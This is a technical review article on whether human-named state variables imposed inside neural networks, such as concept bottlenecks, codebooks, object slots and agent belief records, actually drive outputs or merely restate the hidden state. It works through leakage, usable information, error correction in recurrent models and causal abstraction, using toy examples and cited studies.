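# Imposed ontologies in neural networks: do engineered state variables drive behaviour or only restate the hidden state?

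## What it means to impose an ontology on a network's internal state

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors, and ordinary training doesn't specify what the numbers in those vectors mean. A designer imposes an ontology by choosing a set of concepts, categories or symbols in advance and requiring some of the numbers to represent them. For example, a bird classifier may have to produce a score for "black wings" before it can name the species. Computer-vision researchers were building such classifiers by 2009. Networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon beat them on accuracy, but interest in the earlier approach returned around 2020, largely because people wanted networks they could inspect and correct. A separate, disputed question is whether the network computes its answer through the named numbers, or computes it much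 as it would have anyway and produces the named numbers alongside.

### Hidden states and the structures designers put on them

A network's hidden state, usually written h, is the vector of activations it computes at some layer or time step. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, computes a hidden state of 3,072 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its 32 layers. Training rewards only good outputs, so a fact such as "this passage is about dogs" tends to be spread over many of those numbers, each of which also helps to represent other things. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) point out in *Codebook Features* that the numbers are also continuous, so no feature is ever fully off.

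Researchers commonly look for a concept in such a vector by training a probe, which is a small model (often a single linear layer) that takes h as input and predicts whether the concept is present. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read from h, but the rest of the network may not use the pattern the probe relies on.

When designers impose an ontology on a network, they choose where each concept will be represented, so they don't have to search for it. The network's representation of each element of the ontology is a state variable, written c here.

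The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, to which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave its standard form. One part of the network, g, maps the input x to a short list of human-named concepts, and a second part, f, maps the concepts to the output, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In their main example the network looks at a knee x-ray, scores ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, and grades the arthritis from those ten scores alone. Training requires annotated concepts as well as right answers. The designer can train f on the true concepts (an independent bottleneck), train g first and then f on its predictions (sequential), or train both together (joint) to minimise

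task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how heavily mistakes about the concepts count. Later designs often give each concept several numbers instead of one. In the general form that Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out, a scoring function condenses those numbers into the probability that a user sees, while f takes the numbers themselves. The display and the working input can therefore differ.

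A discrete latent is an internal variable that can take only a finite set of codes, named or unnamed. The usual method, vector quantisation, computes an ordinary vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook (*Variable-rate discrete representation learning*, 2021). *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) builds a robot controller that assigns each situation one code from such a list. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks inside language models, replacing an activation vector with the sum of the few codes most similar to it. This is a weaker imposition than a named concept because the designer fixes only the format. Training fills in the content, and somebody works out afterwards that a certain code stands for, say, months of the year.

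Object slots divide a vision model's hidden state into several vectors of equal size, each meant to represent one object. For a picture of a red cube beside a blue ball, one slot should describe the cube and another the ball. The designer supplies the category "object" and the number of slots, and training determines the rest.

Agents built on language models often keep the structure outside the activations, in text that the model writes and later receives back as input. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) updates a typed belief state after each search. This state contains a probability, a confidence level, evidence for and against, and open questions. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which has a model play text-based games, limits the belief record to what the agent has observed or can infer from its observations, and excludes plans and intentions.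 *Belief-State Engine* (2026) keeps the belief entirely outside the language model, as a probability distribution over a finite list of possible situations.

### One variable, three wirings

A toy network has a hidden state of two numbers, h1 and h2, and one state variable, c, which is labelled "black wings" and equals 1 when h1 is positive and 0 otherwise. h2 is positive when the bird is on water and negative when it is on land. The network has to detect photographs of one species, which is the only black-winged bird found on water in this example. The four combinations of wing colour (black or not) and location (water or land) occur equally often.

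| Photograph | h1 | h2 | c | Graded score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: black wings, water | 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | yes |
| B: black wings, land | 0.85 | −1 | 1 | 0.70 | no |
| C: pale wings, water | −0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | no |
| D: pale wings, land | −2.2 | −1 | 0 | 0.10 | no |

The graded score squashes h1 into the range from 0 to 1 with the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−h1)). Rounding it gives c.

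Suppose the output depends only on the hard value c. Photographs A and B have the same value of c, so the best the network can do is give "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both and 0 for C and D. Setting c to 0 on photograph A lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0. The variable is essential because the output has no other source, but the network is less accurate because c omits the fact about the water.

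If the output reads the graded score instead, the rule "yes if the score exceeds 0.8" gets all four photographs right, even though the output still has no access to h2. This works because joint training can raise h1 when the bird is on water, as it has in the table, so the size of the score also carries information about the water. Checking the label doesn't reveal this, because the label is correct for all four photographs. But if a user decides that the bird in D has black wings and sets the score to 0.95, the network answers yes, when the correct answer for a black-winged bird on land is no. Researchers call the extra information in the score "leakage". It also occurs outside toy examples. On pictures whose named concepts are weak predictors of the answer, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports 99.9% task accuracy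 for the graded design and about 24% for two variants with a tighter restriction after the scores.

The remaining wiring gives the output both c and h. Two quite different rules now solve the task:

- Answer yes if h1 − 1.5 is above zero. The four photographs give 0.7, −0.65, −2.35 and −3.7, all correct. The variable c has no weight, so flipping it on A changes nothing.
- Answer yes if 3c + 2·h2 − 4 is above zero. The values are 1, −3, −2 and −6, again all correct. Flipping c on A takes the value from 1 to −2, and the answer becomes no.

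The wiring diagram, the accuracy and the displayed labels are identical in the two cases, so you can't tell from them whether the network uses c. The direct path from h to the output is a side channel, and real systems often have something like it. For example, the forecasting agent receives its full message history along with its belief state. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change, commonly have a memory vector h alongside a sampled variable z. Koh and colleagues describe the extreme case, a multitask network that predicts the concepts and the answer as separate outputs, so setting a concept by hand cannot change the answer.

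In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) trained Phi-3-Mini so that 16 of the 3,072 numbers in its hidden state would flag five topics, among them dogs and programming, and left the other 3,056 unconstrained. The network came to rely on the flags, although Ye and Cui had reasonably expected it to leave them unused. When they forced on the flags for animals and dogs, a request for a funny story produced one about a dog. When they also forced on the programming flag, the story was about a dog that learned to code. The paper slightly overstates the result by treating this reliance as unprompted. In the first stage of training, Ye and Cui fed the correct flag values into every layer, which made the flags useful to the network before it had to produce them.

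### Four claims in one word

People who call a state variable "load-bearing" may mean that it carries information the hidden state lacks, that the output depends on it, that the output depends on the content its label names, or that imposing it changed what the network learned. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

New information is the easiest property to separate from the rest. In the toy network, c never adds any because it is a function of h1. A value from outside the network can add information, as when a radiologist reports a bone spur that the network missed. But new information can have no effect on the output. Suppose an engineer adds an input for c, with a weight of zero, to a finished network whose output depends on h2 alone. If a birdwatcher who saw the actual bird enters its wing colour, the output stays the same. Conversely, a variable that the network computes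 entirely from h can fully determine the output, as c does when the output depends only on its hard value.

The fact that a network's output depends on a variable is little evidence that the variable's label is correct. Suppose the output of a finished network depends on h1, which tracks dark backgrounds, and somebody labels h1 "black wings". The label doesn't change the network, and changing h1 still changes the answer, although wing colour plays no part. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a milder version of this problem in trained models. When they reduced the knee x-ray model to one concept at a time, jointly trained models had a root mean square error of 0.44 to 0.50 on the severity grade, while predictors given the true value of the same concept did worse, at 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained concept must therefore carry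 information beyond what its label describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, separates variable from label by defining a concept as a pair, made up of the variable the model computes with and the description a person sees. The report gives the example of a variable described as "sports" that also encodes gender. Someone could predict perfectly how changing that variable affects the output and still misunderstand what it encodes.

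The output can also depend on the named content without using the named variable. The rule h1 − 1.5 responds to wing colour without using c, and a network trained without concept labels could use the same rule. Evidence that a classifier uses wing colour is therefore not evidence that it uses the state variable.

Imposing a variable can also change what a network learns, even if the output never uses that variable. On a task where only water matters, a concept loss could force h1 to track wing colour while the output went on using h2 alone. The multitask network of Koh and colleagues comes close to this. Training on concepts that had no path to the answer reduced its error rate on bird species to 16.2%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Ye and Cui measured the change in the hidden state more directly. After they installed the flags, probes restricted to the other 3,056 numbers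 identified the five topics with 71.9% accuracy on average, down from 82.3% for probes on the whole original state. For finance, a topic with no flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. Information had moved, but plenty was still readable outside the flags. Other methods leave the network unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a trained model's hidden state as a long list of mostly inactive features, and *AlignSAE* (2025) ties the concepts of a chosen ontology to particular features in that list.

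In the sense that matters most for reading and correcting a network, a variable is load-bearing if two of the claims hold: the output depends on the variable, and it does so through the content that the label names. The opposite is a recoding, which expresses h in other coordinates and gives the rest of the network nothing it could not already use.

### What designers and sceptics each hold

The Guide Labs report argues that standard training objectives don't require representations to divide into meaningful units, so tools that look for such units afterwards may be looking for something that was never there. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents, in which belief, intent and truthfulness overlap in the same activations, and a small change of context can redirect an agent without any belief having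 visibly changed. Designers therefore put named variables on the path to the output, so that a person can read them, correct a wrong one and see the answer change accordingly. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reasons that because all the information passes through the concepts, they should explain the prediction well.

Designers also expect better generalisation, and have some evidence for it. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species appeared against one kind of scenery in training and another in the test. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on how the test data differ from the training data.

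Sceptics reply that the training objective only requires the concept to be recoverable from the variable, which is much weaker than what the label implies. Almudévar and colleagues observe that a variable encoding the entire input would meet this requirement. A network trained for accuracy will use any spare capacity or alternative route available to it. The sceptical view can hold even if the labels are accurate. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports implicit symbolic structure in networks that nobody designed to have any, so a label might simply name structure that would have formed anyway.

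Espinosa Zarlenga takes a position between the two. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a network restricted to them ends up like the toy network that outputs 0.5 for both A and B. On this view, some surplus information is acceptable as long as the network still responds properly when someone sets the concepts by hand. That seems the right requirement for a variable whose purpose is correction. It is less reassuring for a user who only reads the display, because the display omits whatever the surplus contributed.

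*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that called for action. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model with no imposed concepts, flagged 45% of the hazards, yet a probe on its hidden state ranked a hazardous case above a benign one 98.2% of the time. The probe's score probably overstates how well the hidden state encodes hazards. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages, so a probe that only distinguished the two sources would already score about 83%. Even so, the model often failed to act on hazards that the probe could detect.

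In the same study, named variables failed to close that gap. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B routes its computation through more than 33,000 labelled concepts. On the physician-written cases, the best setting of the hazard-related concepts repaired 17 of 85 missed hazards but broke 25 of 47 correct detections, so a clinician using the controls this way would have lost more correct warnings than they gained. Switching off concepts at random repaired 26 and broke 29, a difference the experimenters could not distinguish from chance. The best setting switched the hazard-related concepts off, which is a strange way to get more warnings, and the experimenters had picked those concepts by their activation statistics instead of their labels. The result therefore counts more against this way of steering than against every named variable in the model.

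## What theory can settle before any experiment

Mathematics alone rules out one of the four claims behind the word "load-bearing". If a network computes a state variable only from its hidden state, the variable cannot carry information that the hidden state lacks. The proof is a few lines long and holds for any architecture and training method. The variable may still be useful, and most of the theoretical dispute is about how it could be useful without adding information.

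### A computed variable adds no information

Mutual information, written I(Y; Z), is the average number of bits by which knowing a variable Z reduces uncertainty about a quantity Y. Y can be anything, such as a bird's species, the time of day or an entire photograph.

In a concept bottleneck model the input x produces the hidden state h, and h produces the state variable c:

x → h → c.

Anyone who already has h learns nothing more about Y from c. This holds even if the network adds random noise when it computes c, provided the noise is unrelated to Y. In symbols, I(Y; c | h) = 0. There are two ways to add up what h and c reveal together, depending on which you look at first, and both must give the same total:

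I(Y; h) + I(Y; c | h) = I(Y; c) + I(Y; h | c).

The last term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, because observing another variable never increases uncertainty on average. Therefore I(Y; c) ≤ I(Y; h), which is the data-processing inequality.

The four bird photographs from the toy network illustrate the inequality. The answer is yes for only one of them, so the uncertainty about the answer is 0.81 bits, and the hidden state removes all of it. The hard value of c removes 0.31 bits, since it rules out the two pale-winged birds but doesn't separate A from B. The graded score is different for each photograph, so it also removes the full 0.81 bits, which is the most any function of h1 and h2 could remove.

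Concept labels bring in outside knowledge, because somebody had to look at the x-rays and mark the bone spurs. Training stores that knowledge in the weights, which are then the same for every image, so c is still a function of h. The labels may well have changed h itself, but the inequality doesn't cover that.

The whole argument depends on the chain. A state variable with a source other than the current hidden state can escape the inequality, and this happens in real systems in several ways:

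- The variable outlasts the activations it came from. Suppose an agent playing a text game writes "cellar door locked" in its belief record at turn 3. By turn 40 the message about the door has dropped out of the text the model receives. A hidden state computed from the remaining messages has no information about the door, but the record does.
- A person or a separate program sets the variable. The radiologist's correction of a missed bone spur is one case, and a program that keeps its own tally of the raw observations is another.
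- The variable has an input of its own. If c comes partly from a photograph's location tag, and the rest of the network sees only the pixels, c can reveal where the bird was when the picture is too blurred to show it.

Persistence is the easiest of these to overrate. The belief record can contain only information that was in the hidden state at the time of writing or already in the record. If the model receives its full message history at every step, as the forecasting agent does, a record written by the model contains nothing that the history lacks. The record might save the model from recomputing something, but that is a different benefit from adding information.

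### What a limited reader can extract

The inequality also applies to the hidden state. A network computes h from the photograph, so h can't contain more information about the species than the pixels do. The same is true of every layer, but the layers are still useful because they turn the pixels into something from which a simple final step can read the answer. A variable can therefore be useful without adding information.

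Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with anything you might want to predict, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. With ordinary computing resources, though, the encrypted message is close to useless. Decryption makes its information usable without adding any in the standard sense.

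Their definition starts from a reader, meaning whatever makes the prediction, and a set V of all the prediction rules available to that reader. Each rule f takes an observation, or no observation, and returns probabilities for the possible values of Y. The remaining uncertainty after seeing Z is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

H_V(Y | Z) = the smallest average of −log f[Z](Y) over all f in V.

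The usable information in Z about Y is the reduction from having no observation at all:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | Z).

The set V must also let the reader ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian spread, it equals the total variance of Y times R², the share of variance explained by a regression.

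A change to the bird task shows how a recoding can help a limited reader. The network now has to flag birds whose wing colour is usual for the place, black on water and pale on land. The two hidden numbers are each either 1 or −1, and c equals 1 when they have the same sign.

| Photograph | h1 (wings) | h2 (place) | c | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings, water | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
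| Black wings, land | 1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| Pale wings, water | −1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Pale wings, land | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes |

A linear reader forms a weighted sum w1·h1 + w2·h2, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. The weighted sum is w1 + w2 for the first photograph and −(w1 + w2) for the last, so any weights that make "yes" more likely for one make it less likely for the other. The two "no" photographs oppose each other in the same way. The reader therefore does best by answering 0.5 every time, and the usable information in h is zero, even though h has a full bit of mutual information with the answer. Given c, which is computed entirely from h, the same reader can answer correctly and with certainty for every photograph.

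In the original toy task, c makes no such difference, because a linear reader can already get every answer right with the rule h1 − 1.5 > 0. Whether c is a recoding therefore depends on the reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restates the theory in a conditional form, which measures the usable information that one variable adds to another. By this measure, c is a recoding when it adds no usable information to h for a reader limited to the computations that the rest of the network can perform.

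This favours designers who place named variables just before a linear final layer, since that layer can't multiply h1 by h2. Twenty more layers could compute the product, so the case for needing the same variable is weaker when it is placed early in a deep network. But an unnamed unit that multiplied h1 by h2 would help the linear layer exactly as much as c does, so the gain in usable information comes from the computation and not the name. The definition also uses the best rule in the set, whereas a trained network is a single rule that may give c no weight.

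In practice the quantity is fairly easy to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a linear reader, the error of an estimate from N samples shrinks roughly as 1/√N, whereas ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. But the experimenter has to choose the reader. If they choose a linear one when the rest of the network is non-linear, they will credit c with extracting information that the network could have extracted without it.

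### Discrete codes and accumulated error

Another argument for imposed structure is that restricting a variable to a few allowed values can keep errors from accumulating. Recurrent networks update a state repeatedly as they move through a sequence, and each update can introduce a small error. Suppose the state should be exactly 0 or 1, and every update pushes it 0.02 too high. After 25 updates, a state that began at 0 has reached 0.5, and nobody can tell which value it should have. If the network rounds to the nearest allowed value after each update, the error never exceeds 0.02. By the data-processing inequality, rounding can't add information, but it helps here because what it discards is the error.

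Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a large class of recurrent networks can't make this kind of correction. In an affine network each update has the form

new h = A·h + b,

where A and b may depend on the current input but not on h. The class includes state-space models such as Mamba, as well as linear attention, and it is popular for long sequences because such networks can process many steps in parallel.

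The proof is easiest to see in one dimension. Take a series of inputs that should leave the situation unchanged, such as swapping two cards and swapping them back. A network that tracks the cards exactly must map state 0 to 0 and state 1 to 1. The only straight line through those two points is "new h = h", so a state that has drifted to 0.1 comes back as 0.1 and the error remains. A curved function could pass through both points while being nearly flat at each, and it would pull 0.1 back towards 0.

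In general, let r and r′ be the vectors that represent two different situations. Over the whole series of inputs, the affine updates combine into one map, F(h) = Ah + b, with F(r) = r and F(r′) = r′. Subtracting the equations gives A(r − r′) = r − r′, so A leaves every direction that separates two situations unchanged. Errors in these directions add up, and they can turn one situation into another. If the average drift per step is steady, the states become unreadable after a number of steps roughly equal to half the gap between them divided by the drift, which is 0.5/0.02 = 25 in the rounding example.

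Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The three tasks were to track whether a count is odd or even, a position on a cycle of six, and the order of three objects as they are repeatedly shuffled. For each two-layer network, the table gives the longest test length at which the best of 81 training runs was at least 90% accurate.

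| Network | Update | Odd or even | Cycle of six | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | 60 | 60 | did not learn |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | depends on h | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | depends on h | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The pattern fits the theorem, although the token-gated network looks like an exception because it tracked three objects for 1,000 steps with no means of correcting errors. This is consistent with the theorem, since a small enough drift can take longer than the test to cause a mistake. The odd-or-even task is also a weak test, because an affine network can handle it by flipping the state at each step, which flips the sign of an error without enlarging it.

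Adding a small amount of noise to the hidden state at step 20 gave a more direct check. The disturbance shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps in the tanh and state-gated networks, but grew in the token-gated network. It also shrank in the Mamba variants, but only because everything in their state decays, including the content. Across the affine networks that learned the three-object task, the step at which the spread within each situation passed half the gap between situations predicted the length at which accuracy failed, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Accuracy failed somewhat later than that step, when the spread was about equal to the gap.

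These results are good evidence for error correction but much weaker evidence for imposed codes. Every network in the comparison has a continuous state, and the successful ones learned to correct their errors without a codebook. On the three-object task, Chung and colleagues also tried several ways of making the update depend on h. Tanh, ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), taking maxima or minima, and sorting pairs of numbers all reached 1,000 steps, but rescaling the whole vector didn't help. Snapping the state to the nearest code would also make the update depend on h, so adding this step to an affine network should remove the obstacle, though a designer who can use a tanh network has less need for it.

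Correction by rounding depends on the distance between codes, not their names, so an unlabelled codebook would work as well as a labelled one if it had a separate code for each situation that matters. Rounding can also do harm, because once an error exceeds half the distance between codes, the network rounds to the wrong code and erases the evidence of the error. Chung and colleagues limit their claims to recurrent networks tracking small, exactly defined sets of situations. The analysis doesn't extend to attention-based models, which don't carry a single state forward from step to step.

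### Rebuilding the hidden state from meaningless scores

The case for recoding also has a proof behind it. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study bottlenecks that designers add to a finished network. The designer freezes the network up to its last hidden state, inserts a layer of concept scores, and trains a new final classifier on the scores. In the proof the weights that produce the scores are random numbers, so the scores have no meaning whatever. The final classifier can nevertheless reproduce the original network's output exactly, under these assumptions:

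- The hidden state has d numbers, but all the hidden states that occur lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions. Each can be written as h = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length one.
- The last step of the original network is linear, followed by the standard softmax formula that converts scores into probabilities.
- There are K scores, with K at least m. They equal σ(Ph), where P is a fixed matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

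Applying σ⁻¹ to the scores c gives PUz. Because P is random, different lists z produce different scores with probability one, so z = (PU)†σ⁻¹(c), where † denotes the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse when K = m). Multiplying z by U gives back h, and the final classifier can then apply the original last step.

Take a hidden state of three numbers (d = 3) that always lies in a tilted plane (m = 2), so that h = (z1, 0.6·z2, 0.8·z2). Two scores are enough (K = 2). With round numbers in place of random ones, and no squashing function, let them be

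s1 = h1 + h2 + 0.5·h3 and s2 = h1 + 2·h2 + h3.

Substituting the formula for h gives s1 = z1 + z2 and s2 = z1 + 2·z2, so z2 = s2 − s1 and z1 = 2·s1 − s2. For example, the hidden state (2, 0.6, 0.8) has scores of 3 and 4. These scores give z2 = 1 and z1 = 2, and putting those values into the formula for h gives (2, 0.6, 0.8) again.

Suppose the original network outputs yes when h1 + h3 is positive. For this hidden state, the sum is 2.8. The final classifier can compute the same number from the scores as 1.2·s1 − 0.2·s2, so it needs only a single linear layer, with no separate step to rebuild h.

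A bottleneck can be the only route to the output and still be a recoding of the hidden state h. In this example, we can arbitrarily label s1 "black wings" and s2 "hooked beak". The output has access to h only through these two scores, and the accuracy is identical to the original network's. If a user lowers "black wings" from 3 to 2, the sum drops from 2.8 to 1.6, so the output depends on the score but not on wing colour.

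Each assumption matters:

- With only the first score, the hidden states (2, 0.6, 0.8) and (1, 1.2, 1.6) both give 3, and no classifier can tell them apart.
- If a hidden state leaves the plane, reconstruction goes wrong. The state (2, 1, 0.5) has scores of 3.25 and 4.5, from which the formula returns (2, 0.75, 1).
- If the network rounds each score to 0 or 1, nothing can undo the rounding. Two binary scores distinguish at most four cases, although a long list of them could still narrow the hidden state down considerably.
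- If the network squashes the scores with tanh, the final classifier has to undo the squashing, and a purely linear classifier can't do that exactly.

There is evidence that real hidden states cluster near a curved surface whose dimension, m, is far smaller than the dimension of the activation space, d, and they probably don't lie in a perfectly flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues use an existing theorem to cover the curved case. The number of random scores needed to preserve distances on the surface grows roughly in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, and sharply curved surfaces need more. Preserving distances is not sufficient to recover the answer, so the final classifier must also be flexible enough to learn the inverse of the map from hidden states to scores. Earlier work showed, without assuming a surface, that the expected error of random scores goes to zero as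 the number of scores, K, approaches d.

The proof shows only what a classifier could do. It doesn't show that training finds this solution, or that concept scores trained on good annotations behave like random ones. Still, it means that high accuracy after inserting a bottleneck, the most common evidence for one, no longer counts as evidence, and experiments with random concepts on real photographs support this. The classifier can exploit meaningless scores only because it was trained on them, so one remedy is to train it on the true concepts instead, as in Koh and colleagues' independent bottleneck. Its weights then suit the labelled content, and random scores would produce mostly wrong answers.

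### Matching any network to any algorithm

Both sides in this dispute say things like "the network represents wing colour here and uses it there". Causal abstraction is the usual way to make such statements precise. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and an alignment map that translates the hidden state into those variables and back. To test the proposal, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, translates both hidden states into variables, copies the value of one variable from the second into the first, translates the result back into a hidden state and runs the rest of the network. If the output is what the algorithm would give after the same substitution, the proposal passes that trial. The share of trials passed is the interchange intervention accuracy.

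Unlike probing, this test requires the network's behaviour to change in the right way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this requirement is no restriction if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as text strings and digital images are. No two inputs may share a hidden state at any layer. At every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some hidden state. The network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Finally, it must solve the task.

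A sufficiently flexible map between hidden states and an algorithm's variables can act as a lookup table. Because every input has its own hidden state, the map can identify the input and compute the variables from it. After a substitution, the map can then return a hidden state that happens to produce the required output. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only stores the result.

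Sutter and colleagues then showed that training can find such maps. Their language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested small language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task. With a flexible map, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly while their weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task.

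In a separate task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike in the same way. With linear maps, the intermediate variables appeared to be available in the earlier layers but hard to reach in the last. Flexible maps recovered them equally well in every layer, so the variables' apparent location depended on the choice of map.

Philosophers had a similar argument about computers decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, which is a machine with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A rock passes through a series of physical states over an afternoon, and somebody can label those states afterwards to fit the rules of any automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the argument fails, and gave an account of implementation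 under which a system must meet very strong constraints to implement a given automaton. A natural objection to the rock example is that the labels cover only what happened that afternoon, not what would have happened after a different input.

After that reply, Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the particular run of an automaton executing a program. Shagrir later argued that the available theories of implementation still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Sutter and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock argument, because causal abstraction tests what would happen under other conditions, and networks still pass those tests when the map is unrestricted.

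So the maps must be restricted. If they have to be linear, the theorem no longer applies, and on the language task the success of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance much more closely during training. That is encouraging, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the restriction. Some networks appear to encode concepts in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Choosing a family of maps is much the same problem as choosing a reader for usable information, which researchers debated for years in work on probes without settling it.

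Another possible check is to test the map on new cases. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used different people's names from those used to fit it, as you'd expect from a lookup table. A map that reflected the network's own method should have carried over to the new names.

Designers of imposed ontologies decide before training which number will stand for "black wings", so they don't have to search for a map between numbers and concepts afterwards. If someone changes that number and the output changes as the label predicts across many new photographs, a cleverly chosen map can't be the explanation. This advantage is smaller when people name the codes after training, as they do with learned codebooks, because choosing names is partly a way of fitting a map. Sceptics who claim that ordinary networks already contain the same symbols depend most heavily on maps fitted afterwards.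 They need evidence from maps too simple to have created those symbols, preferably tested on inputs that weren't used to fit them.

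## What the state variables contain beyond their labels

A designer can decide in advance which number in a network stands for "black wings", but that number may also represent other things. In the first toy network, for example, the graded score also indicated which birds were on water. Since 2021, researchers have found such extra information in trained networks, disagreed about its causes and built several ways to measure it.

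### Two forms of leakage and a way to measure them

Leakage, the information in a state variable that its label doesn't account for, takes two forms. If c is a concept's true label and ĉ is the score the network computes for it, task leakage occurs when ĉ contains more information about the final answer y than c does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when ĉ contains more information about a second concept than c does. Only the excess counts as leakage, because the true labels can themselves be correlated. If most black-winged birds also have hooked beaks, for example, even a leakage-free score for "black wings" helps predict whether a bird has a hooked beak.

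Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage about the answer as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

The first term, H(y | c), is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when you know the true labels. The second is what remains when you know the scores as well. Take 16 photographs for the bird task, with a score that tracks water only loosely:

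| True label | Score | Photographs | Right answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| black wings | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| black wings | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| pale wings | 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
| pale wings | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is yes for four of the eight black-winged birds, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for each. The pale-winged birds leave none, so H(y | c) averages 0.5 bits. The score divides the black-winged birds into two groups of four, each split three to one, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per bird. These birds are half of the photographs, so H(y | ĉ, c) is 0.41 bits, and the leakage is the difference, 0.09 bits. In the original toy network, the score separated the two black-winged birds perfectly, so the leakage was the full 0.5 bits.

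The formula counts surplus only when it bears on the answer, so the pale-winged birds contribute nothing here. Even if their scores of 0.3 and 0.1 indicate where they are, the answer for them is no regardless.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate leakage with a decision tree. They first let the tree split only on the true labels. In the example, it splits on whether the wings are black, and then there are no labels left to split on. They then let it split on the scores. Splitting the black-winged group at a score of 0.8 lowers its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.81, and this gain of 0.19 bits is the leakage within that group. The tree also shows which inputs are affected, which an average over the whole dataset can't do.

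With a hundred concepts, there are too many combinations of labels to count in a table. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two classifiers and compares their average surprise. One predicts the answer from the true labels, and the other also receives the scores. On artificial data with controlled leakage, the estimate fell as the leakage fell in nearly every setting, most steadily when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although leakage itself cannot be. The choice of classifier matters, as the choice of reader did for usable information, because a weak classifier misses surplus that a stronger one could use.

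### The parity experiment

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage occurs even when the concept network is trained without any knowledge of the task. This conflicts with the explanation given by Margeloiu and colleagues, who had attributed leakage to joint training because it rewards a score for helping with the answer.

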